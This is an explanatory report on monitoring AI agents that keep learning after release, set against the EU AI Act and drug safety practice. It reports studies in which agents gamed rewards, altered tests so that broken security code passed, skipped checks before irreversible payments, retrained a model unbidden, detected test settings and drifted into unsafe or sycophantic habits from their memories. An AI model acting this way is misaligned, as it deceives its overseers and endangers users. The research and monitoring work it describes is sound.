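# Post-market monitoring of AI agents that keep learning, and of their interaction with other AI systems

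## What post-market monitoring is, and what it means for an agent to keep learning

Post-market monitoring is a company's work to track how its product behaves once people are using it and to correct any problems. Makers of medicines and medical devices have long had to do it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act extends the duty to companies that sell certain AI systems. Some of these systems, unlike medicines, change after they are sold. An assistant that handles a firm's orders may keep notes on what worked or write itself new tools, and its maker may train the next version on its conversations. The assistant may also interact with other companies' AI systems, which change too.

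### Why testing does not end at approval

Regulators approve medicines based on trials that are often too small to reveal rare side effects. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives the usual sizes in *From laboratory to patients* (2025) as 20 to 100 healthy volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then hundreds to thousands. If a side effect affects one person in 10,000, the chance that a trial of *n* people includes no case is 0.9999 to the power *n*. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 people, the figure EMA gives. With 1,000 participants, the chance of seeing even one case is just under 10%.

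Most trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 people and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), a summary of a JAMA study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved more than 200 new medicines from 2001 through 2010, and nearly a third of them later had a safety event, such as a new boxed warning. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved by the accelerated route had a later safety action, with a median of 2.2 years to the first one.

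Larger trials would not fix all of this. EMA explains that researchers exclude patients who have other illnesses or take other treatments, because otherwise they could not tell what caused a change. This is a sound method, but it hides harms that come from combining a medicine with other treatments or illnesses.

Terfenadine, an allergy tablet sold in the United States from 1985, is the textbook case of an interaction effect, a part of the outcome that appears only when two things operate together. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of dose prediction, explains that when someone takes terfenadine alone, its effect on the heart normally never shows because the body converts nearly all of the drug into a useful and harmless substance. The antifungal drug ketoconazole blocks that conversion, so terfenadine builds up in the blood and can disturb the heartbeat, sometimes fatally. A trial of terfenadine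 alone, however large, could have missed the danger. In *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use*, the FDA teaches from the 1990 case of a 39-year-old woman who was taking prescribed terfenadine and added ketoconazole on her own initiative. She had palpitations and fainted. The manufacturer wrote to doctors that August. In July 1992 the FDA asked for a stronger warning, and the company sent out 600,000 messages carrying it. In 1997 the FDA moved to take terfenadine off the market, having concluded that warnings had made the dangerous combinations rarer but would almost certainly never end them.

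Reports from use revealed it. EMA asks anyone who reports a suspected side effect for the batch number and for the other medicines the patient took around the same time. The equivalent details for an AI agent, its exact version and the other systems it interacted with, are much harder to supply.

The AI Act's monitoring duty resembles the one for medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU's law on such devices, requires manufacturers to gather and analyse data "actively and systematically" throughout a device's lifetime. They must also report a statistically significant rise even in incidents that are not serious, if it could upset the balance of benefit and risk. Article 72 of the AI Act also uses the words "actively and systematically" in its duty for high-risk AI systems, which are those whose uses are subject to the Act's fullest product duties.

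The comparison with medicines has limits. A company can put an AI agent through 30,000 test tasks without endangering anyone, so rare failures are easier to catch before release than a drug's rare side effects. But *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards institute NIST, argues that tests before release take place mostly in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. An agent may also handle the same task differently on two occasions, and some models have detected that they were being tested. Finally, an agent that keeps learning can change after it is tested, whereas the terfenadine tablet that a patient swallowed in 1990 had the composition that the FDA had approved, whatever the trials had missed about the drug.

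### What an agent consists of

The AI Act divides responsibility between a provider and a deployer, both defined in Article 3 (European Commission online edition). The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software company sells an agent that buys supplies, and a hospital uses it to order gloves, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Post-market monitoring is the provider's job, although most of what there is to observe happens where the deployer uses the system.

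An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. The hospital's agent checks the stock, asks suppliers for quotes, negotiates the price and places the order. It is built around a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, so anyone who loads the same checkpoint a year later gets the same model.

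They do not necessarily get the same agent. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, use the word "harness" for everything around the model: its standing instructions, its memory, its library of skills and the code that connects them. Nearly all software stores records, but *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a stored record towards an agent's learning only when later behaviour draws on it. Unlike a log kept only for auditors, a note that a certain wholesaler usually concedes at the second offer is memory in this sense if the agent looks it up before it negotiates.

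*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by four parts that can change: model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it does things, and which component does them). Together with the agent's standing instructions, these parts make up the agent state, which determines how likely each action is at a given moment. Because a language model's output depends partly on chance, an agent in the same state may act differently in identical situations.

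Two hospitals that install the same agent on the same day start with identical copies. If the agent keeps a memory, the copies will probably differ within a week. A provider with 500 such customers has 500 diverging agents to monitor, possibly all under one version number.

### Three kinds of change

Engineers use "drift" to mean a change over time in a system's behaviour or inputs. The term covers three situations that are easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to rerun the pre-release tests on the current agent every week.

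Sometimes the system is fixed and the world changes. Chen and colleagues distinguish shifts in the topic of the tasks, in the workflow that a correct answer requires, and in the whole domain. Such a shift can look slight from outside. In one of their test sequences, the agent has the same tools throughout, but users in the first block of tasks leave out a necessary detail that the agent should ask for. In the second block, users supply every detail, and asking needlessly counts as a fault. An agent with a fixed habit of asking would do well in the first block and badly in the second. Its score on the old tests would stay the same, apart from chance variation, which is the sign that the world has changed and the agent has not.

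In some cases the provider updates the system occasionally, by releasing a new checkpoint, rewriting the instructions or adding a tool. Each change has a date, and the provider can test it before customers get it. The agent's score on existing tests stays the same until that date and may differ afterwards. Much of the difficulty falls on deployers. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' publication said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features against their own policies in time.

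A continually learning agent changes through its own use. Shao and colleagues write the process as an update rule, which in terms of the agent state *s* reads

*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *τ*, *r*)

where *τ* is the record of what the agent did in a task, *r* is the feedback it received, and *s*′ is the state in which it begins the next task. Apply the rule after every task, and the state at the end of a month depends on the whole month's history, including the order in which things happened. There need be no release date and no person who approved the change. Scores on the old tests creep between one release and the next, and at each customer they creep differently.

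Little of an agent's continued learning has to involve changing the model's weights. Chen and colleagues note that retraining a large model after every session costs far too much, and that training it further on a handful of recent interactions is known to degrade its general abilities. Rewriting the harness is cheap and takes effect immediately. A provider can therefore truthfully say that it has not changed the model, even though a customer's agent no longer behaves like the one the provider tested. Shao and colleagues found cases where the changed agent behaved less safely.

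The distinctions between these kinds of change are not always clear. If a provider retrains its model each week on customers' conversations, it chooses when the model changes, as with any update, but the model learns from use, so the agent counts as continually learning. A product can also undergo all three kinds of change in the same week, in which case you cannot separate their effects from the weekly score alone.

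### What "interaction with other AI systems" can cover

EU legislators addressed both learning and interaction in recital 155 of the AI Act, part of the preamble that gives the law's reasons. They wrote that monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to "learn" after release. They also wrote that providers should, where relevant, examine a system's "interaction with other AI systems", a phrase that here includes devices and ordinary software. The European Commission's *Recital 155* makes these points in separate sentences and does not connect them.

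Article 3 contains 68 definitions, and "interaction" is not among them. In ordinary language the word covers at least these channels between an agent and its counterpart, the other AI system with which it exchanges something:

- Messages. One agent writes to another, as when a buyer's agent makes an offer and a seller's agent answers it.
- A shared file or website. One agent leaves text or data where another later reads it. The two never address each other, and neither provider need know that the other's system exists.
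- Prices in a market. Each system sets its price after looking at the prices of the rest, so that all of them respond to one another through public numbers.
- Training data. One system's output ends up in the material on which another company trains its model. The effect may arrive months later, and it is the hardest of these to trace to its source.

Official guidance still covers this only partly. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, ranging from whether a system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on society. One category is for interaction with people, but none is specific to interaction with other AI systems. The companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published in July 2026, makes "Multi-Agent Stability" a separate principle, but places it under testing and deployment rather than under the later heading of operation and monitoring.

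### A purchasing agent and its counterpart

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent orders gloves every week from a wholesaler, whose AI agent, from a different provider, handles the sale. Before release, the purchasing agent's provider tested it against a typical seller's agent and found that it bargained sensibly. For two months the hospital pays about €4.00 a box, but then one Tuesday it pays €4.60.

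The invoice would look the same in each of the following cases. Gloves may simply have become more expensive. The purchasing agent may have changed because staff gave good ratings when deliveries came early, and its memory now holds a note that accepting an offer quickly brings the goods sooner. Or the seller's agent may have changed, because its provider released a new checkpoint on Monday night or because it has recorded that this customer no longer walks away. It is also possible that both agents changed and that neither change would have mattered much by itself. A buyer that accepts quickly loses little if the seller does not exploit the habit, and a seller that holds firm gains little if buyers leave, but the two behaviors together raise the price.

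A seller's agent can also learn habits that lose its owner money. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that connects refunds with good ratings in its memory and begins to offer refunds that nobody asked for. A purchasing agent that dealt with it for a few weeks could easily record that complaints bring money back, and start to complain about gloves that have nothing wrong with them, without anyone at the hospital telling it to.

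The new habit of the wholesaler's agent counts as continual learning for the wholesaler's provider, but as a change in the outside world for the hospital's provider. The hospital's provider will not detect it by rerunning old tests each week, because those tests contain the wholesaler's agent as it was before release. Suppose each of the two agents changes once a day, at different hours, and never returns to an earlier state. After thirty days they will have passed through sixty new combinations of states, while the test before release covered only the starting combination.

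Ordering gloves probably does not make an agent a high-risk AI system, so its provider may not have to monitor it under Article 72. But the same situation arises in uses that the Act does classify as high-risk. For example, an employer's system for screening job applications now reads letters written by candidates' own AI systems, and the systems on either side may have changed since the last round of hiring.

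A patient who reports a side effect can read the batch number off the box and list the other medicines in the cupboard. To investigate the €4.60, the hospital's buyer would need the states of both the purchasing agent and the seller's agent at the same hour on Tuesday morning. But the purchasing agent may since have rewritten the memory that held its state, and the seller's agent's state belongs to another company.

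## How an agent changes after release

In the update rule of Shao and colleagues, *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *τ*, *r*), the agent's state *s* comprises its model, memory, tools and workflow, any of which can change after each task. The record *τ* includes what other systems did during the task, so an agent can learn bad behaviour from them. The feedback *r* may be external, such as a customer's rating, or the agent's own assessment of its work. The update method *f* varies by product, from a training run on a large computing cluster to the agent adding a line of text to a file.

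Designers choose *f* to maximize total utility over a series of tasks, Σ *u*(*τ*, *r*), and *u* usually measures performance. Safety counts only if someone includes it in *u* or limits what *f* may change. If a purchasing agent stops double-checking suppliers' bank details and finishes its orders sooner, *f* may well keep that change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), therefore treats proposing an update, selecting it and putting it into effect as separate steps. It argues that success on one task is evidence that an update is useful, but does not give permission to apply it more broadly.

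### Weights: retraining on live use

The survey also notes that the weights of deployed language models mostly stay fixed. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, is an exception. Its coding agent, Composer, writes and edits software at a user's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how the company retrains Composer on its customers' use. RL is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely when a reward follows it. One cycle runs like this:

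1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, and its software records how they respond to the agent's work.
2. The company collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from these sessions and turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the weights in the light of those rewards, and applies the adjustment.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses.
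5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so users could in principle encounter 144 checkpoints in thirty days. Cursor keeps the cycle short because it wants to train each model on that model's own behaviour. Using records from an older checkpoint would make training harder and more likely to reinforce a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

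At this pace, much depends on the fourth step, because a test that looks only for significant losses will miss small ones, which can add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in every generation has lost 40% after fifty generations. Cursor could release fifty checkpoints in eleven days. Nobody has shown that Composer declines in this way, but Cursor would need statistics that cover the whole series of updates to rule this out.

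Cursor trains on customers because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. A model may also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, a later version of the model, says on an investor's podcast (Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*) that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then tries tricks to raise its reward. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual training, makes the broader commercial argument that a company gives up performance indefinitely if it ignores the feedback its deployed system receives.

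Cursor compared the retrained Composer 1.5 with the earlier version in an A/B test, in which some users get one version and some the other. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two figures measure the user reactions that the training rewards, so they are evidence that the method does what Cursor built it to do, but they don't show whether the code became more or less secure.

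### Which reward hacks users would notice

Live training also produced reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Composer has to make a tool call in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example in which that call was invalid. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0 (Cursor does not publish the real values). If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt with a valid call scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is worse than the 0 for an invalid call whenever *p* is below one half. Training therefore favoured invalid calls on hard tasks until Cursor began to count them as failures.

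The other hack was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Some ambiguous requests do call for a question, but the reward did not penalise asking too often, and the share of responses with an edit began to fall. Cursor changed the reward to stabilise that share.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts it. Real users have work to finish and will object, so each hack becomes in effect "a bug report". This is plausible for the broken tool calls, which leave a user with nothing. However, the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and a reward hack is by definition a case where it does not. Users' objections therefore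 have to reach the company by some route other than the reward. Objections to the needless questions apparently did not reach Cursor, since it says it caught the problem "through monitoring". One extra question looks like care to an individual user, and the pattern appears only in the editing rate across many users.

Users might not notice other hacks. An agent might write code that works but contains a security hole, and the user would keep the edit. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but the hole might be discovered three months later, after as many as 430 more checkpoints. Some hacks would even please the user, because the harm falls on someone else. If the hospital's purchasing agent learned to win refunds with false complaints, the hospital would pay less and the wholesaler would lose the money.

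Small faults in long tasks are another gap. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, which describes a later model, explains that one error among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. To address this, Cursor inserts a written hint at the point of the error, measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model towards the changed probabilities for that step alone. This works for errors that someone has already identified.

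Composer 2.5 also found shortcuts in its simulated training. According to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache in one case, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the code it was supposed to write. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring tools. A user who needed the function might have called them resourceful, and outside a training exercise they sometimes would be. User feedback is good at exposing failures that quickly annoy users, but it cannot replace direct measurement of other failures.

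### When the training data are harmless

Experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest that screening training data is not enough to keep a retrained model safe. They examined models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and learns from whether the solutions run correctly. After training, the models did better on nearly all the mathematics and programming tests, but every one of them responded less safely to harmful requests. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps over 200 steps, safety declined gradually.

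The self-made problems contained nothing dangerous. When the researchers trained one model only to imitate the correct solutions, its rate of safe responses was 52.25%, even lower than the 63.5% under the original method. They suspect that training for performance overwrites shallow safety training. An extra round of safety training raised another model's rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. These models were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and learned from problems they had set themselves, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a product like Composer.

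Even a provider that never retrains its model may have to check that the weights are still the ones it released, because an agent could change them. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a laboratory test in which a coding agent was told to fix an application's wrong answers. The agent retrained the application's model, which the agent also ran on, although nobody had told it to train anything.

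### Memory that weakens refusals

An agent with fixed weights can learn from very little feedback. In the experiments of *Learning on the Job* (2026), the weakest feedback was a single bit after each task, indicating whether the final state of a database was correct. Commercial systems may use richer feedback and a human check. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* describes a sales agent that reported 11,450 orders instead of 10,891 because it had counted test orders. A user marked the answer as wrong, the system drafted a lesson, and a person responsible for the data approved it. The agent then retrieved the lesson for later questions and got a different count right. The demonstration used synthetic data, but it shows where a company can review a lesson from one task before the agent uses it in others. Many agents write their own notes without such a review.

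Shao and colleagues tested how strategies that an agent writes for itself affect its refusal of harmful requests. They had a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of real software problems and distil strategies from its attempts. They then tested it on 160 requests for malicious code. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights had not changed. Its success rate on a sample of 50 ordinary software problems rose from 46% to 60%, so a provider that monitored only task performance would have seen an improvement.

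Memories make the prompt longer, and long prompts can themselves degrade a model's behaviour. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the added length explains the change in behaviour. Its agents, built on seven models, gathered experience only from benign tasks on websites or in a simulated household. For five of the models, the study then replaced this experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that agents built on these five models carried out.

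| Model | Before learning | With experience | With equally long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length explains little of the increase, so the content of the memories must explain most of it. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and usually found that the agent had applied a harmless procedure in a dangerous setting. The memories recorded how to complete tasks but contained little about when to stop. Agents acted unsafely more often when they retrieved more memories at once.

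Some of the increase occurred because the agent had become more competent rather than less cautious, though the harm would be the same. In a minority of cases, the agent had mainly learned the correct output format from the memory, so it could now complete a harmful task at which it would previously have failed. These made up 38.9% of the cases for Claude-4.5-Sonnet in the household tests.

The researchers also tested agents every 20 steps as the agents kept learning. Unsafe behaviour rose sharply at the start and then stayed high. No model returned to its original level, and safety declined further in runs of about 800 steps.

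### Lessons learned from ratings

An agent that learns from ratings can also engage in reward hacking without retraining. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each listing past actions and their satisfaction scores. They gave these to seven models, along with a new request for each case. In one medical case, the history showed poor scores for sending people to hospital. When the user then reported a gunshot wound, Gemini-2.5-Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Claude-4-Sonnet, given a gunshot case, told the user to call an ambulance and explained that safety must override satisfaction scores.

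On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases with the histories and in none without them. The models varied widely, with GPT-5 failing in 14 of the 40 cases in one run and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 39. The researchers had written the histories to tempt the models, so the average is weak evidence of how often such a record would build up in ordinary work.

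To see how the habit forms, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with the model Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund after round 50 and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to earn good scores. Shao and colleagues contrast this with the gradual decline they saw in retraining. The evidence for this contrast comes from only one simulated service desk and ten test questions, and Zhao and colleagues' agents instead showed a sharp rise at the start. Still, a monthly test could easily miss a change that follows from a single conversation.

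*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of biased ratings. The study gave nine models a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries, then gave them three related tasks in a row, adding each response to the memory. In 108 cases the models gave advice on subjects such as health and money, and in 83 they had to operate tools. Without ratings, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 75.9% in the first round to 80.1% in the third. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, the rate rose from 71.6% to 87.8%.

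Xie and colleagues attribute these failures largely to memory, and their control test supports this for the advice cases. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave unsafe advice in 27.3% of first-round cases without memory, against 67% with the contaminated memory. In the tool cases, however, memory made little difference. Qwen3-32B failed in 78.3% of first-round cases without memory and 77.1% with it, and the other model they checked showed a similarly small difference. Those tasks were apparently hard for the models to do safely, whatever the memory contained.

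### Notes that outgrow their occasion

The most recent evidence concerns notes that agents write after reasonable requests. In *The Memory Trap* (November 2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues tested six models, five of them versions of Anthropic's Claude. In one experiment, the agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated file, and asked for confirmation. The user replied that there was no need to keep asking. The agent wrote a note for future sessions, and the researchers gave it that note in a new session with a simulated task where much more was at stake, such as a payment run.

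Before they had notes, Sonnet-4.6 and Opus-4.7 took an irreversible action without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases. With notes, the rate rose to 66 to 81% for Sonnet and 35 to 58% for Opus, depending on the set of tasks. The notes also made the agents less likely to run checks that they could have done without interrupting anyone.

Liang and colleagues define the error in terms of scope, where sc(*H*) is the set of situations to which the user's original request properly applies and sc(*m*) is the set that the note covers. An agent overgeneralises in writing if sc(*m*) includes situations outside sc(*H*), as when "no need to check with me" about one clean-up becomes a rule never to ask. If an agent follows its notes exactly and a permission is safe only in the original situation *c*₀, a note that mentions *c*₀ prevents any misuse. If the note omits *c*₀, the agent misuses the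 permission in every other situation, so its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(*x* ≠ *c*₀), the share of later tasks that differ from the original one.

An agent can also overgeneralise when it reads a note, by applying it beyond its stated scope. Even raw transcripts of the original session, which lose no context, raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10 and 60%. This risk of misreading makes notes hard to audit. Judged by their wording, 93% of the notes were broader than the user's instruction, but the broadest were not consistently the most harmful. Even true and relevant memories can mislead. In the tests reported in *Memadapter* (2026), adding only such memories cut models' accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%.

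Shao and colleagues proposed that models draw more on their safety training when the stakes are high, since models resisted bad lessons more often in medicine and finance than in customer service. But the stakes of Liang and colleagues' tasks had a median rating of 9 out of 10, and the models still failed. The difference is probably that a gunshot wound is mentioned in the request, while an agent finds a wrong bank account only if it checks, and the note had led it to stop checking.

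Another of their experiments bears on Cursor's argument about users. It involved tests, which are small programs that check whether other code gives the right output. The agents first worked on cases in which the code was correct and a test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. In later cases the test was right and the code, a security safeguard, was broken. One such safeguard gave unknown users an administrator's powers. Agents with notes from the earlier work hid the fault in 33 of 60 attempts, while agents without notes did so in none of 15. They usually hid it by changing the test to expect the wrong answer, so a developer would see every test pass and have no reason to complain.

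More capable models are not always safer in this respect. On a benchmark whose tests can be passed only by violating the specification, notes raised Opus-4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while the rate for Fable-5, the strongest model, went from 18% to 19%. But other notes did affect Fable-5. After users had described being hurt by feedback that didn't point out their errors, it claimed to find flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%.

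*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of models, sixteen in all, on two openly available personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent. In a typical case, a user insists that throwing belongings away is always wrong. The agent saves this claim and, in a later session, includes it in a decluttering guide for the user's clients. When an agent had saved such a claim, its later answers relied on it in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not. The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved claims they would have repeated anyway. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same task.

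Newer models failed less often. For GPT models on Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol. But for the newest models as a group, saving a claim still raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%. The software around the model could matter as much as the model. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs on Hermes-Agent and 20.7% on OpenClaw. A provider therefore cannot learn much about its agent from someone else's test of the same model.

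### Repairing a memory

The simplest remedy is to give the agent an instruction. Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9% with no loss of performance on ordinary problems, and the failure rate in the cases with satisfaction scores fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Neither rate returned to the level measured in agents without memory. In Xie and colleagues' tests, safety instructions reduced unsafe advice in the first round from 76.2% to 55.5%, but did little in the cases with tools.

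Correcting the memory itself tends to work better. When Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for rewriting misleading entries, and web search for the advice cases, Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate of unsafe advice fell from 67% to 19% in the first round. After three rounds of biased ratings, the rate was 30% with these tools and 80% without them. Most models became worse at recognising misleading entries as the rounds went on, which suggests that it is better to correct a memory early.

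Mao and colleagues compared remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. On Hermes-Agent, failures fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% when a user took the claim back in conversation. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note reduced them to 30.3%, and telling it to treat all notes as unverified reduced them to 27.8%. After two requests to correct or delete, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes, even though the answers had improved. A provider that receives such a request should check the notes as well as the agent's next reply. Strongly instructing the agent not to save claims worked about as well as editing them afterwards.

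Providers could also let agents remember their refusals. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refused harmful tasks, unsafe behaviour rose much less. But the agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks, apparently because they became too ready to refuse.

### Tools and workflow

When an agent writes a tool for one task and keeps it for later tasks, it also keeps the assumptions built into the tool. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks, the first harmless and the second containing a security trap. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack an archive and later use it on an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool was faulty or because the agent left out a check when using a sound tool.

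Agents can also adopt tools that other people have published. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of these projects, and 69.0% when it was told to assess each project's safety first. They recommend an automatic scan before an agent stores any tool and a second check when it reuses one, but they did not test this for tools that agents write themselves.

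One experiment changed an agent's workflow using a program that searches for the arrangement of steps that scores best on coding problems. The workflow began as a single step that wrote an answer. After 20 rounds, it wrote three answers independently and then chose among them. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the choosing step tended to select the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. A reviewer who read the new workflow would have found nothing suspicious. Adding a safety reminder to the choosing step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

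### Evidence from products in use

Almost all of these figures come from simulations designed to bring out failures, and the studies by Shao, Zhao and Xie and their colleagues used models that newer ones have since replaced. Liang and Mao and their colleagues found that the memory problem persists in models from 2026, though its rate varies widely. Neither team observed real customers over months of use.

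These techniques are reaching products. Microsoft is adding "procedural memory" to its agent infrastructure so that agents can retain successful ways of doing a task, according to Shivam in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*. Cursor's account of Composer is one of the few from a company that retrains a model on live use. It describes two hacks that Cursor found and fixed, but gives no way to estimate how many Cursor missed.

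Research on repair has a similar gap. Chen, Feng and colleagues found little evidence on whether fixing an agent's bad memory also fixes the notes, tools and routines derived from it, or whether the fix lasts once the agent starts learning again. A provider that deletes a harmful note cannot tell from these studies whether the agent will write a similar one later.

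## Why one approval is not enough, and how to check a stream of updates

A provider that has repaired its agent will want to test it again, and must then decide how long the new result holds. Let *R*(*s*, *D*) be the rate at which an agent in state *s* fails on tasks from the mix *D*, which includes the requests, documents and counterparts it meets. A test before release estimates *R*(*s*₀, *D*₀). Use then changes the state to *s*ₜ, and the agent's actions change what it meets next, so the mix becomes *D*ₜ. The hospital depends on *R*(*s*ₜ, *D*ₜ), but the test measured neither that state nor that mix.

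This argument does not assume that the agent gets worse, since an agent that improved every day would outgrow its test results too. How fast the evidence ages depends on two differences, which add up to the total change:

*R*(*s*ₜ, *D*ₜ) − *R*(*s*₀, *D*₀) = [*R*(*s*ₜ, *D*ₜ) − *R*(*s*₀, *D*ₜ)] + [*R*(*s*₀, *D*ₜ) − *R*(*s*₀, *D*₀)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of learning, measured on today's tasks. The right-hand bracket is how much *R* would have changed for a frozen copy of the original agent as the tasks changed. A provider that has kept such a copy can estimate both by running the old and new agents on a sample of today's tasks. Rerunning the old tests on the current agent gives *R*(*s*ₜ, *D*₀), which does not appear in the equation. It shows that the agent has changed, but not how well it handles its current tasks.

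Both differences may be small, and probably are for many products, but the provider still needs evidence of this. There is little research on how to collect it. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on the validation of agents by their main concern and counted 105 on how agents behave, but only 14 on whether evidence stays valid over time. A study cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) suggests that the problem is real. It tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

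### When an agent changes its own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a mathematical form to the step in which a system changes what it meets. In their opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. A provider that keeps retraining on live data computes

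*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average loss ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over data *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

so that each round fits a model to data that the previous model helped to produce.

Whether this process settles depends on three numbers. The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. The smoothness *β* limits how abruptly the slope of the loss changes, and *γ* measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, that factor is below one, and retraining converges to a single model, which they call performatively stable because further retraining leaves it unchanged.

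Suppose the purchasing agent predicts the price of a box of gloves and bases its opening offer on the prediction, and the wholesaler charges €2.00 plus half the predicted price. With squared error as the loss, *β* equals *γ*, so the condition is *ε* < 1, which holds here because *ε* is 0.5. If the agent starts by predicting €4.60, the wholesaler charges €4.30. As the agent retrains on each new price, the price falls to €4.15, then to about €4.08, and eventually settles at €4.00. If the wholesaler instead charges 1.2 times the prediction minus €0.80, a prediction of €4.00 would still be correct, but a prediction of €4.10 leads to a price of €4.12, then €4.14, and the price keeps climbing.

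Retraining can also make a model keep alternating between the same predictions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise, so each retraining switches the prediction between 1 and 0. The same might happen with a navigation app if drivers crowded onto a road it showed as clear. The app would then show the road as jammed, and drivers would avoid it until it was clear again.

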